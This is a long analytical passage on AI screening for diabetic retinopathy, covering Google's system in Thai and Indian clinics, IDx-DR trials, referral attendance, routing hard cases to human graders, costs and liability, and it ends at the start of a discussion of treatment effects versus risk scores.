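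Thailand has had a free national screening programme since 2013. According to *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, staff photograph each eye once, without drops to widen the pupil, and a trained grader in the region decides whether the patient needs an eye doctor. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018) reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Most patients lived at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually work. The health ministry aimed to screen at least 60% of patients each year but reached fewer than half, partly because it had too few trained graders.

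*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the wait for a result. A nurse took the photographs and looked at them first. If they seemed normal, the nurse usually collected them for several weeks before emailing the batch to a distant specialist, who replied within another week or two. If something looked wrong, some nurses sent the picture by instant message and usually had an answer in days. The whole process could take up to ten weeks, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020).

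### Accuracy on old photographs

The 2018 study compared Google's system with 13 regional graders on 25,326 readable photographs from the Thai programme. The graders were eye doctors and trained nurses or technicians. In the study, referable diabetic retinopathy meant disease graded moderate or worse, which is serious enough that the patient should see an eye specialist.

| | Google's system | Regional graders |
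| --- | --- | --- |
| Referable retinopathy: sensitivity | 97% | 74% |
| Referable retinopathy: specificity | 96% | 98% |
| Macular oedema: sensitivity | 94% | 61% |
| Macular oedema: specificity | 98% | 99% |

The graders' sensitivity for referable retinopathy ranged from 41% in one region to 95% in another, so a patient's chance of a correct referral depended heavily on where they lived. True sensitivity was probably a little lower for both the graders and the system, though this is unlikely to explain the gap of 23 percentage points between them. Retinal specialists settled the cases where the two disagreed but reviewed only a sample of those where they agreed, so a case that both missed would usually have counted as healthy.

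Limiting the study to readable photographs turned out to matter more. The researchers excluded 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs (15%) because the system, the grader or both judged them too poor to read. This is a fair way to measure how well a system or grader reads photographs, but a clinic still has to decide what to do with patients whose photographs are unreadable.

### Eleven clinics

Beede's team visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months, watching nurses use the system and interviewing them. With the system, a patient could in principle have a result in less than ten minutes.

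MIT Technology Review reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images as ungradable. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones to protect its accuracy. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Without dilating drops, a pupil opens wide only in the dark, so a bright room tends to produce a dim picture. The cameras also varied. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists cameras in the Thai programme with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels.

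A blurred photograph may be worth rejecting because the blur could hide the only sign of disease. But Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, notes that an experienced clinician may know how to allow for conditions in the clinic, and that clinicians differ over which images they can read. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* reports the same variation in an American programme, where the share of images that readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%.

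At first, the study's rule was to refer every patient with an ungradable image to an eye specialist, usually at another clinic on another day. One reason to refer these patients, according to the American paper, is that about half of them have some significant eye problem. Far fewer seem to have diabetic retinopathy, the disease the Thai programme was screening for. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first photographs were ungradable. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had some, and 28% still had ungradable photographs.

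A referral could mean a long journey and a day's lost pay for the patient. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a photograph that looked healthy to them and they had to refer the patient, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing the photograph.

The internet connection also delayed screening, because the system ran on remote servers and each photograph had to be uploaded before anyone could see a result. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

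Some things did go well. A nurse who got a positive result could refer the patient at once, and Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients alone, as "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients didn't much mind whether a person or a machine read their photographs.

Most of the nurses were comfortable judging whether a retina was abnormal but could not tell how severe the disease was. They hoped the system would help them get better at this and give them evidence to show doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one said. A grade could help persuade the doctors, but a nurse who wants to learn also needs to know what in the photograph led to the grade.

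### The prospective study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the accuracy study that ran alongside the fieldwork. The study covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. It excluded people who already had a diagnosis of serious retinopathy or a history of laser treatment or surgery on the retina.

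The system produced a result and a referral recommendation during the visit. As a safety measure, retinal specialists from the region then checked every image. The study calls them over-readers. A separate panel of three retinal specialists supplied the reference answers. These are the results for vision-threatening disease, which means severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema:

| | Google's system | Specialist over-readers |
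| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Negative predictive value (share of unflagged people without the disease) | 95.5% | 92.4% |

The system missed about 9% of cases and the specialists missed about 15%, a statistically significant difference. The result is strong because the system was compared with retinal specialists, using photographs from ordinary clinics.

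The predictive values are harder to interpret because they are inconsistent with each other. Given the system's sensitivity and specificity, a positive predictive value of 79% implies that about 16% of patients had vision-threatening disease. The negative predictive value should then be about 98%, so the researchers may have calculated the two figures on different groups or weighted them differently. Earlier Thai surveys found disease this serious in only about 6% of people with diabetes. At that rate, about 56% of the patients the system flagged would have it.

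Patients got a quick answer, but a specialist over-reader still had to look at every photograph, so a health ministry cannot conclude from the study that the programme could manage with less specialist time. The study also did not test what would happen without that check.

In all, 2,412 patients (31.5%) got a referral for retinopathy, macular oedema, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. Retinal Physician reports that 8% to 39% of images in the study were rejected, presumably depending on the clinic. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary published with the study, calls wider benefits such as better attendance after an immediate result and less work for graders "implied but unproven". It adds that patients who accept a referral may find no specialist care available.

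### Following 1,000 patients

A system can match specialists on readable photographs and still lead to treatment for only a small share of the people who need it. The example below follows 1,000 patients from photograph to treatment. The assumptions are:

- 6% have sight-threatening disease, as in the earlier Thai surveys.
- The system rejects photographs from 20% of patients, who are as likely to be ill as the others. All of them get a referral.
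- On the remaining photographs, it has the sensitivity and specificity from the prospective study.
- 36% of referred patients attend. This is close to the figure that LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports for patients with referable disease after AI screening in Tanzania.
- 80% of the ill patients who attend get treatment in time. This number is a guess.

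| Stage | Patients | Of whom have sight-threatening disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographed | 1,000 | 60 |
| Referred because the photograph was ungradable | 200 | 12 |
| Referred because the system found disease | 79 | 44 |
| All referrals | 279 | 56 |
| Attend the specialist | 100 | 20 |
| Treated in time | 16 | 16 |

The system misses only four of the 60 ill patients, yet 44 of them go without timely treatment. Four out of five people who make the journey do not have the disease. Changing one assumption at a time shows where the losses come from:

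| Change | Referrals | Treated in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 279 | 16 |
| The system reads every gradable photograph correctly | 248 | 17 |
| The system rejects half as many photographs | 188 | 16 |
| A specialist can read 40% of the rejected photographs and refers only the ill patients among them | 204 | 16 |
| 60% of referred patients attend | 279 | 27 |

A flawless model would lead to treatment for one more patient, while better attendance would lead to treatment for 11 more. Rejecting fewer photographs would spare 91 people a referral, but it would not save anyone's sight in this example, because all patients whose photographs are rejected get a referral anyway.

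Those unnecessary referrals can also harm the ill patients if specialists are short of time. Suppose the specialist can see only 50 of the 100 people who attend. If the clinic takes them in random order, it will see about ten of the 20 ill patients. If it sees the patients flagged for disease first, it will reach about 17, because a flagged patient has a 56% chance of being ill, compared with 6% for someone whose photograph was rejected. The clinic can't prioritize this way if the referral slips read only "see a specialist", because it can't tell which patients were flagged.

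The old arrangement was not necessarily better. With the Tanzanian attendance rate for standard screening (18%), the Thai graders' sensitivity for disease of this severity (60%), and the same rejections, only about six patients would get treatment in time. Using the system's sensitivity instead would raise that to eight, while changing only the attendance rate, to the one for immediate results, would raise it to 12. If immediate results also bring more people to the specialist in Thailand, they may help more patients than the system's greater accuracy does.

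### Changes since the first clinics

During the study, Beede's team changed the rule for ungradable images. Patients with these images had been referred automatically, but under the new rule an eye specialist first reviewed the image and the patient's medical records. This reduced unnecessary journeys but added work for specialists, who were in short supply. The team also considered training nurses to use judgment in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images.

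The best data on later use come from India, where Aravind Eye Hospitals has used the system since 2018. Brant and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google or its sister company Verily, analysed a random sample of photographs taken of 4,537 patients at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. By then the system had screened more than 600,000 people. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye, and used drops to widen the pupil if none were readable.

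On readable photographs, the system detected severe or proliferative retinopathy with 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity. It graded four of these cases as moderate, which was still enough for a referral, so all 146 severe cases met the referral threshold. With a sample of that size, the true rate of missed referrals could still be as high as about 2%.

Ungradable images remained common. The system rejected 20.9% of the photographs, while the American eye doctors who provided the reference answers rejected 13.1%. The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people, perhaps because older people more often have cloudy lenses or pupils that don't open fully. Under Aravind's rules, an ungradable photograph of either eye led to a referral. In the sample, 947 photographs were ungradable, compared with 674 that the system graded as moderate retinopathy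 or worse. Some of the 947 may have been first attempts that staff later replaced with better ones, so the share of patients referred for this reason could be lower than these counts suggest.

Brant and colleagues also estimate that at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative retinopathy have been referred through the system since 2019. They multiplied the 600,000 people screened by the 3.7% of the sample who had the disease. This is a plausible estimate of referrals, but it doesn't measure how many of those people saw a specialist or had treatment.

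In October 2024, Google announced that it was licensing the model to Forus Health and AuroLab in India and Perceptra in Thailand. The partners aimed to provide six million free screenings over ten years, but still had to obtain local regulatory approval. Google said in February 2025 that about a million of these were planned for Thailand. That is roughly 100,000 a year, which would reach fewer than 2% of the country's six million diabetic people annually.

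*Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that the system had provided more than a million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026. It gives no figures by country, but the earlier Indian total suggests that most were in India. Google had also worked with Thailand's Department of Medical Services on the system's cost-effectiveness and on a route into public hospitals, according to *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand* (Hagen). The department has registered a study comparing AI screening with screening by health workers, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, but the entry contains no results.

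Thailand's plans for AI screening are now much larger than Google's project. On 6 November 2026, the health ministry signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer that includes developing AI screening for retinal disease, with the aim of expanding screening from two million people to four million. The announcement, published by the Thai news site Sanook (2026), does not mention Google's system.

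### Was the prediction ever the problem?

Many people in the field attribute the problems found in the Thai fieldwork to poor implementation. *From Proof of Concept to Production*, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, uses the fieldwork as an example of the gap between a proof of concept and a working product. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* similarly argues that developers should design AI around people and keep monitoring it after launch. On this view, the predictions were fine and the clinics needed darker rooms, faster internet and a better referral rule.

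Much of the evidence supports this. The system read photographs from real clinics at least as well as retinal specialists did. Slow uploads are unrelated to prediction quality, and Beede's team dealt with the worst feature of the referral rule without changing the model.

Early problems with deployment explain the ungradable images less well, because the rejection rate in India was about 21% after years of use, even with repeat photographs and eye drops available. Part of this rate comes from the patients' eyes, since human graders could not read 13% of the photographs either. The rest depends on a software threshold. Brant and colleagues say that the developers set it to favour diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle choose a different setting.

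How strictly a system rejects poor photographs affects its published accuracy. Suppose 100 people have the disease, and a lenient system reads all their photographs and detects 88 cases. A strict version rejects the 20 worst photographs and detects 76 of the other 80 cases. Its reported sensitivity is 95% instead of 88%, though it found 12 fewer cases. If all 20 rejected patients see a specialist, the strict version is safer, because only four cases go undetected instead of 12. If only a third of them go, about 17 cases go undetected, and the lenient version is better. The right threshold therefore depends on whether patients can get to a specialist.

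The Thai system may not have been too strict, however. In the 2018 study, specialists settled disagreements between the system and regional graders about whether a photograph was readable enough to grade for retinopathy. They agreed with the system 71.5% of the time. Lowering the threshold could have led to more wrong answers.

Implementation problems are also a sufficient explanation only when the product reads photographs well. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a 2025 study from India, tested several AI systems for use in public clinics. Their sensitivity ranged from about 60% to 98% and their specificity from 14% to 96%. A clinic using the worst of these systems would get inaccurate predictions in addition to any problems with lighting or transport.

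Implementation mostly explains the problems with Google's system, but that is a weak defence of prediction-only design. The remedies include a second look at rejected images, eye drops, a way to prioritise the most likely cases, and help getting to appointments, none of which a more accurate grade would provide. If Thailand doubles the number of people it screens, it would also need enough specialists to treat the extra patients it finds. Retinal Physician cites a long-standing public health rule that facilities for diagnosis and treatment should be in place before screening begins.

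## Screening systems that decide alone or pass on hard cases

In the Thai clinics, a specialist still reviewed every photograph that Google's system had graded. An autonomous system's output takes effect without this review. With deferral, the system handles some cases itself and passes the others to a person.

### Software that makes the referral decision

In April 2018, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorized IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The software, now called LumineticsCore, reads retinal photographs of adults who have diabetes but no known retinopathy. It reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, and American guidelines already recommend an action for each result, so clinic staff don't have to interpret a score. Patients with no disease or mild disease need another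 check in a year, and the rest should see an eye specialist.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care practices. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and were given four hours of training. They took two photographs of each eye, and the software checked within seconds whether these were good enough. If they weren't, the operator could try up to three times, then use drops to widen the pupils and try up to three times more. About a quarter of patients needed drops, and 96.1% got a result.

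A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin supplied the reference answers, using wider photographs taken by professionals. For the 819 people with both a result and a reference answer, the system did this:

| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The published sensitivity is 87.2% and the specificity 90.7%. The specificity is a little higher than the value calculated from the table because the researchers adjusted for having recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases.

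In ordinary use, the software would have told the 25 missed patients to come back in a year. This would probably have done most of them little harm, because it caught every case in the more severe grades, including all 16 with proliferative disease. But it missed 3 of the 19 people whose three-dimensional scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. An almost identical version had found 97% of cases in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by beginners and a less selective group of patients.

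The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement. It also reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system.

### Whether an immediate result gets people to a specialist

An autonomous system can give patients their results before they leave, while a nurse can still explain them and book an appointment. Several randomized trials have tested whether this leads more people to see a specialist.

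Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested the same system in the ACCESS trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. Half had the AI exam during a visit to their diabetes clinic. The other half got a referral to an eye doctor and a scripted explanation of why they should go. All 81 people in the AI group had an eye exam within six months, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

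The 100% is almost automatic, since the patients were already in the building when the exam took place. The paper's other main result is that 16 of the 25 young people flagged by the AI (64%) went to an eye doctor, against the same 22% in the referral group. But the flagged patients had just heard that something was wrong, while the referral group had been told to have a routine check. Counting everyone, nearly the same share saw an eye doctor in the AI group (20%) as in the referral group (22%), so the AI mainly changed which patients went.

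That could still be a large benefit. A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs put the system's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease. Because the trial was randomized, the referral group probably contained about ten cases too, but the 18 exams in that group found none. On these figures, the system found many more cases than a referral that most families ignored, despite its many false alarms. However, the trial was small, one of its authors worked for the system's maker, and the FDA has not cleared the system for patients this young.

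A trial in Rwanda gives the cleanest evidence about timing. Researchers screened 827 people with a different AI system and randomized the 275 it flagged, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. Half heard the result immediately, and the rest heard three to five days later, after a human had graded their photographs, and got text messages and phone calls about it. Only 51.5% of the immediate group went to their appointment, but that was more than the 39.6% in the delayed group (p = 0.048). The true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 24 percentage points.

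*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled these two trials with four non-randomized studies. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), or about one extra attendance for every four people referred, but Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low. The two largest gains, of 37 and 42 percentage points, came from studies that compared flagged patients with a policy of referring everybody, as ACCESS did. Some studies also added phone calls or text reminders, which a clinic could use without AI.

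The attendance rates of 36% and 18% used in the Thai example come from a Tanzanian trial that is newer and much larger, with 2,378 people. Patients in the AI group got their result and counselling face to face. Those in the standard group typically got theirs by phone after two to four weeks, according to the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*. Patients who attended did so an average of 10.9 days after screening in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*.

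The trial counted attendance only within eight weeks. If that period began on the day of screening, patients in the standard group had already lost up to half of it before anyone called them, so some may have attended too late to count. The trial also doesn't separate the effect of a fast result from that of a conversation in person. Still, the Rwandan and Tanzanian results both indicate that telling people on the spot helps. A grader in the clinic could do this too, but an autonomous system is a cheap way to do it where graders are scarce.

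### Saving specialists' time in Bangladesh

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) examines how many patients a clinic can handle. The clinic, in Bangladesh, had three specialists and far more patients than they could see. The researchers randomized 105 clinic days. Every eligible patient with diabetes was examined by the AI system authorized in 2018. On days assigned to AI, patients whose exam showed no signs of disease went home with that result, while on the other days everyone waited for a specialist.

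| | AI days | Other days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible patients | 494 | 499 |
| Diabetic patients who saw a specialist | 858 | 920 |
| Diabetic patients who finished with the AI exam alone | 331 | 0 |
| Specialist hours | 763 | 819 |
| Completed visits by diabetic patients per specialist hour | 1.59 | 1.14 |

Productivity rose by 40%. The specialists worked at the same pace in both groups, seeing 1.12 diabetic patients an hour (patients divided by hours). The whole gain came from the 331 people whom the software sent home. Their places in the queue went to other patients, and eligible patients who still needed a specialist on AI days had more complicated problems on average.

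The clinic scheduled 0.61 treatments for diabetic eye disease per AI day and 0.70 per ordinary day, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial therefore shows that the clinic served more people, but not whether more of them kept their sight. Measured against human graders, the system had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0%. If those rates held on AI days, the system missed disease in about five of the 331 people who went home. The lead author worked for the system's maker, as in 2018.

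### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

IDx-DR gives its own answer for every patient whose photographs it can read, however doubtful the case. A system with deferral asks for help with some of them. To do this well, it needs two estimates for each case: its own chance of being wrong, which we can call m, and the human's, h. If a mistake costs L and a human reading costs c, passing the case on is worthwhile when

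(m − h) × L > c

If a mistake costs $500 and a reading costs $10, the human has to be at least two percentage points less likely to err.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 retinal images, of which 800 are clear and 200 unclear. The machine errs on 2% of the clear images and 25% of the unclear ones. The human errs on 5% and 10%, respectively.

| Who reads the images | Errors on 800 clear images | Errors on 200 unclear images | All errors |
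| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine alone | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| Human alone | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Machine reads clear images, human reads unclear ones | 16 | 20 | 36 |

Routing removes 40% of the human's errors and 80% of the human's work, even though the machine is worse than the human overall. It also avoids the trouble dispatchers and radiologists had combining a machine's prediction with their own judgment, because either the machine or the human decides each case alone.

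Routing would do better than the human alone unless the software put about 44% or more of each kind of image in the wrong pile. If it misplaced a tenth of each kind, there would be about 41 errors.

Leaving out the human's error rate is more dangerous. Many systems pass a case to a human whenever their own confidence is low, which researchers call selective prediction. But images that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. If the human in the example erred on 30% of unclear images, passing them on would produce 76 errors, ten more than letting the machine guess. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, distinguish selective prediction from methods that learn to route each case to a human or a model.

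*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple rule to pass on hard cases. A model gives each photograph from a wildlife camera a score from 0 to 1 for whether it contains an animal, and a person receives the photograph if the score falls between two cut-offs. The researchers tried many pairs of cut-offs on past photographs with known answers and human labels. They looked for the pair that made the model and person together most accurate without passing on too many photographs. This accuracy includes human errors, so a pair of cut-offs does badly if people often mislabel the photographs between them.

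On these photographs people were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. A perfect router, which would always pick the correct answer when either had it, would have reached 99.4%. So in most cases where one was wrong, the other was right. Routing depends on such cases, which the Copenhagen recordings lacked.

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu et al., 2019) argues that automating a task includes deciding which cases to give the machine. In its tests on retinopathy images, even simple rules for this decision improved results. Google DeepMind's CoDoC (2023) learns when to accept an existing model's answer and when to rely on the clinic's usual process. On past records from British breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers and an arbitrator, without missing a larger share of cancers. The company described the setting as hypothetical, since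 no clinician received the cases that the system passed on.

Cheng (2026), in *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection*, summarizes a study by Nguyen and colleagues of a model that detects macular oedema on three-dimensional scans. In a real screening programme, its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity were all above 90%, and it flagged uncertain cases for a specialist. Flagging uncertain cases is selective prediction, so its value depends on how well specialists read the flagged scans. A buyer would also want to know what share of scans the model flags, because a model can look very accurate if it decides only the easy ones.

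### Why semi-automated screening was cheaper in Singapore

National programmes mostly consider a simpler division of labour. The software reads everything, sends home the people it considers healthy, and passes everyone else to a human grader. Xie and co-authors (2020) compared this semi-automated design with two others for Singapore, in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*. They estimated these yearly costs per patient:

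| Design | Cost in US dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Human graders read every image | 77 |
| Software alone decides who sees a specialist | 66 |
| Software reads every image and human graders check those it flags | 62 |

Adding people can make screening cheaper because a false alarm leads to a specialist visit, which costs much more than a second look at a photograph. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients need a referral, and the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It flags 90 people correctly and 90 wrongly. At $50 a visit, sending them all to a specialist costs $9,000. If a grader looks at the 180 flagged cases for $5 each and clears 80 of the false alarms, the bill falls by $3,100. If the grader also clears five people who do have the disease, a comparison of screening bills alone would count their cancelled visits as a saving and leave out the harm of missing them.

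The Singapore result is a model's estimate, and the four-dollar gap between the two automated designs could easily reverse elsewhere. Full automation looks better if the software raises few false alarms, if graders are expensive, or if waiting for a grader means patients leave without a result. The last condition matters a good deal, given what happened in Rwanda and Tanzania. Singapore has since adopted the semi-automated form of a system called SELENA+ nationally, according to Retinal Physician.

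Performance varied widely between products in a 2025 study in England, which ran eight commercial systems on 201,438 past screening visits. Depending on the system, between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy were wrongly flagged. If England used the best system to clear healthy patients, human graders would have 77% fewer visits to read, compared with 26% fewer using the worst. According to Retinal Physician, the possible saving is £8 million to £10 million a year. Among established national and regional programmes, however, only Scotland adopted automated triage early, in 2011, and its use has not become widespread.

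### Confident mistakes that nobody sees

The main worry about all these designs is that no person looks at the cases the machine decides alone. In the example with 1,000 images, 16 of the 36 remaining errors are on clear images, which never reach a human. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that autonomous systems improve speed and access but lose the continual feedback clinicians would provide.

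The usual remedy is for people to re-read a random sample of the cases that the software clears. In the model that English researchers evaluated, the sample is 10%. In the example, that is 80 of the 800 cleared images, which would contain on average fewer than two of the 16 errors. Such a check cannot protect individual patients, but it can reveal a rise in the software's error rate. If the rate rose from 2% to 8%, a sample of the same size would contain about six errors.

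IDx-DR can make another kind of invisible mistake because it looks only for diabetic eye disease. Eleven people in the 2018 trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged five of them. An eye doctor doing a full exam would look for this. Patients who hear that their result is normal may reasonably think their eyes are healthy.

How much these misses matter depends on what would happen to patients without the system. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors who examined patients in person found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should. Compared with this, a sensitivity of 87% is a clear improvement. The case for the system would be much weaker in England, where 83% of those invited attend screening and trained graders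 already read their photographs.

### How routing changes the people who receive the cases

If software takes the 800 clear images, the human grader reads only unclear ones. Graders may then get slower or worse at ordinary cases, which they will need to read when the software fails. New graders would also have fewer normal retinas to learn from. None of the trials above estimated Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect, which would show any such loss. Besides serving as a check, re-reading a random sample would give graders some regular practice on ordinary images.

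People may also judge a case differently when they know that a machine passed it on. Most researchers who study deferral use labels that people gave while working alone, and assume that they would give the same labels as part of a team. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with 80 wildlife photographs that their rule had deferred. For each photograph, participants saw that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, both, or neither.

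The messages made a significant difference, and people did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. Perhaps the message made them look harder. It is less surprising that showing the prediction was a disadvantage, because the researchers chose the photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which made its prediction no better than a coin toss. Predictions on deferred cases might be somewhat more useful in a clinic, but hiding them still seems a sensible default, since the model defers on cases it is likely to get wrong and its predictions on those cases add little.

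Changes like this can make routing perform better or worse than estimates based on past data. In the example, if the human's error rate on unclear images rose from 10% to 15%, perhaps because seeing only unclear images is tiring, total errors would rise from 36 to 46. Routing would still produce fewer errors than either the machine or the human working alone, but the gain would be much smaller than planned.

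### Error estimates that fail at a new site

A referral rule or a router depends on error rates measured somewhere else. IDx-DR has produced quite different figures in different places:

| Where | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American adults in primary care | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| Clinic patients in Bangladesh | 93.9% | 84.0% |
| Young Americans in ACCESS | 100% | 78.9% |

Some of the variation comes from the reference standard. The later studies relied on human graders instead of the Wisconsin centre's wider images and three-dimensional scans, so they could overlook disease that the original trial would have counted as a miss by the software. The falling specificity is harder to attribute to the reference standard. Abràmoff and colleagues had already suggested that younger people's retinas reflect more light, which software can mistake for a sign of macular oedema.

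Other products also vary in accuracy. When researchers ran seven systems on photographs of 23,724 American veterans, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (International Centre for Eye Health, 2026) describes a test of four systems on 689 people in Tanzania, in which sensitivity ranged from 84% to 94% and specificity from 70% to 79%. SELENA+, the system Singapore uses, wrongly flagged 27% of the people without referable disease. Several companies declined to take part or did not reply, so the four systems may be better than average.

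The risk in routing comes from the cases the machine decides alone. If a new camera raised the machine's error rate on clear images from 2% to 8%, the combined system would make 84 errors, while the human alone would still make 60. The break-even point is 5%, the human's error rate on those images. The estimate of human accuracy can also be wrong. Graders' accuracy varied so much between regions of Thailand that a rule based on the best region's graders would, in the worst region, send many images to people who read them less accurately than the machine.

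Clinics can test the system locally before switching it on by having people and software independently read the same few thousand images. This is feasible for retinopathy because a panel of specialists can settle the disagreements. It wouldn't work for forecasts of recovery from coma, because deciding which cases to pass to a doctor would require error rates for patients whose life support was withdrawn, and there are none.

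### Who answers for a mistake

If a human makes every final decision, the human usually gets the blame, including for errors that the software encouraged. Digital Diagnostics improves on this for clinics that use IDx-DR by accepting liability in its contracts. It can do this because the software makes one well-defined decision, about one disease, for a specified kind of patient.

Deferral makes responsibility harder to assign. A missed case could be the fault of the model that read the image, the rule that kept it from a human, or the hospital that, to save money, limited how many cases the rule could pass on. If the case did go to a human, that person may object to receiving only the hardest images and too many of them. A contract can divide these responsibilities in advance, but the parties would have to record why each case went where it did. Liability also gives a company a reason to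 fix only the mistakes that are discovered. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may not notice anything for years, so a clinic needs somebody to re-read a sample of the images even if its supplier has promised to pay for mistakes.

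## Choosing a treatment instead of predicting an outcome

A prediction can be enough for a screening system because one action, a referral, suits nearly everyone who has the disease. Many other decisions require choosing among several actions, and the person at highest risk may not be the one a particular action helps most.

A treatment effect is the difference between a person's outcome with a treatment and without it. Outcomes are uncertain, so in practice a doctor has to compare two risks. Suppose that three patients have these chances of dying within a year:

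| Patient | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Treatment effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 60% | 58% | 2 points lower |
| Ben | 30% | 15% | 15 points lower |
| Carla | 8% | 10% | 2 points higher |

A risk score ranks Anna first. Treating 100 patients like her would prevent two deaths, while treating 100 like Ben would prevent 15. Anna may be too ill for the treatment to work, and for Carla the side effects outweigh the small benefit.

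Something similar may happen with radiotherapy for a cancer of the upper throat that has spread to distant parts of the body. *Estimating Individualized Survival Benefit of Consolidative Metastasis‐Directed Radiotherapy Following Chemoimmunotherapy* estimates how much treating the distant tumours raises a patient's chance of surviving three years without the cancer getting worse. The gain was about 21 percentage points for patients at medium risk, 16 for those at low risk and only 5 for those at highest risk. These figures are a model's estimates, not trial results.

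Outside medicine, too, risk can be a poor guide to who will benefit from help. An American programme scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to use training and job-search services. According to a 2003 analysis that Liu, Raji and colleagues discuss, the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

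### What a model learns from treated patients

A doctor needs to know both of Ben's risks to choose a treatment for him. Most models provide neither, because they learn from patients who had a mixture of treatments. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways of handling those treatments, all of which can mislead.

Developers of a risk score sometimes ignore treatments that patients start during the period it covers. QRISK3, which British family doctors use to decide who should get statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), predicts the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Its developers did not account for patients who started taking statins during those ten years. The score therefore estimates risk under the care that patients were getting, but the doctor wants to know the risk without a statin.

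Suppose that a certain kind of patient has an 11% risk without statins, that 60% of such patients start taking them, and that the drugs cut the risk by a quarter, to 8.25%. A model trained on these patients will predict their average risk, about 9.4%. If doctors prescribe statins at a predicted risk of 10% or more, the next such patient won't get them, because the treatment of earlier patients lowered the prediction.

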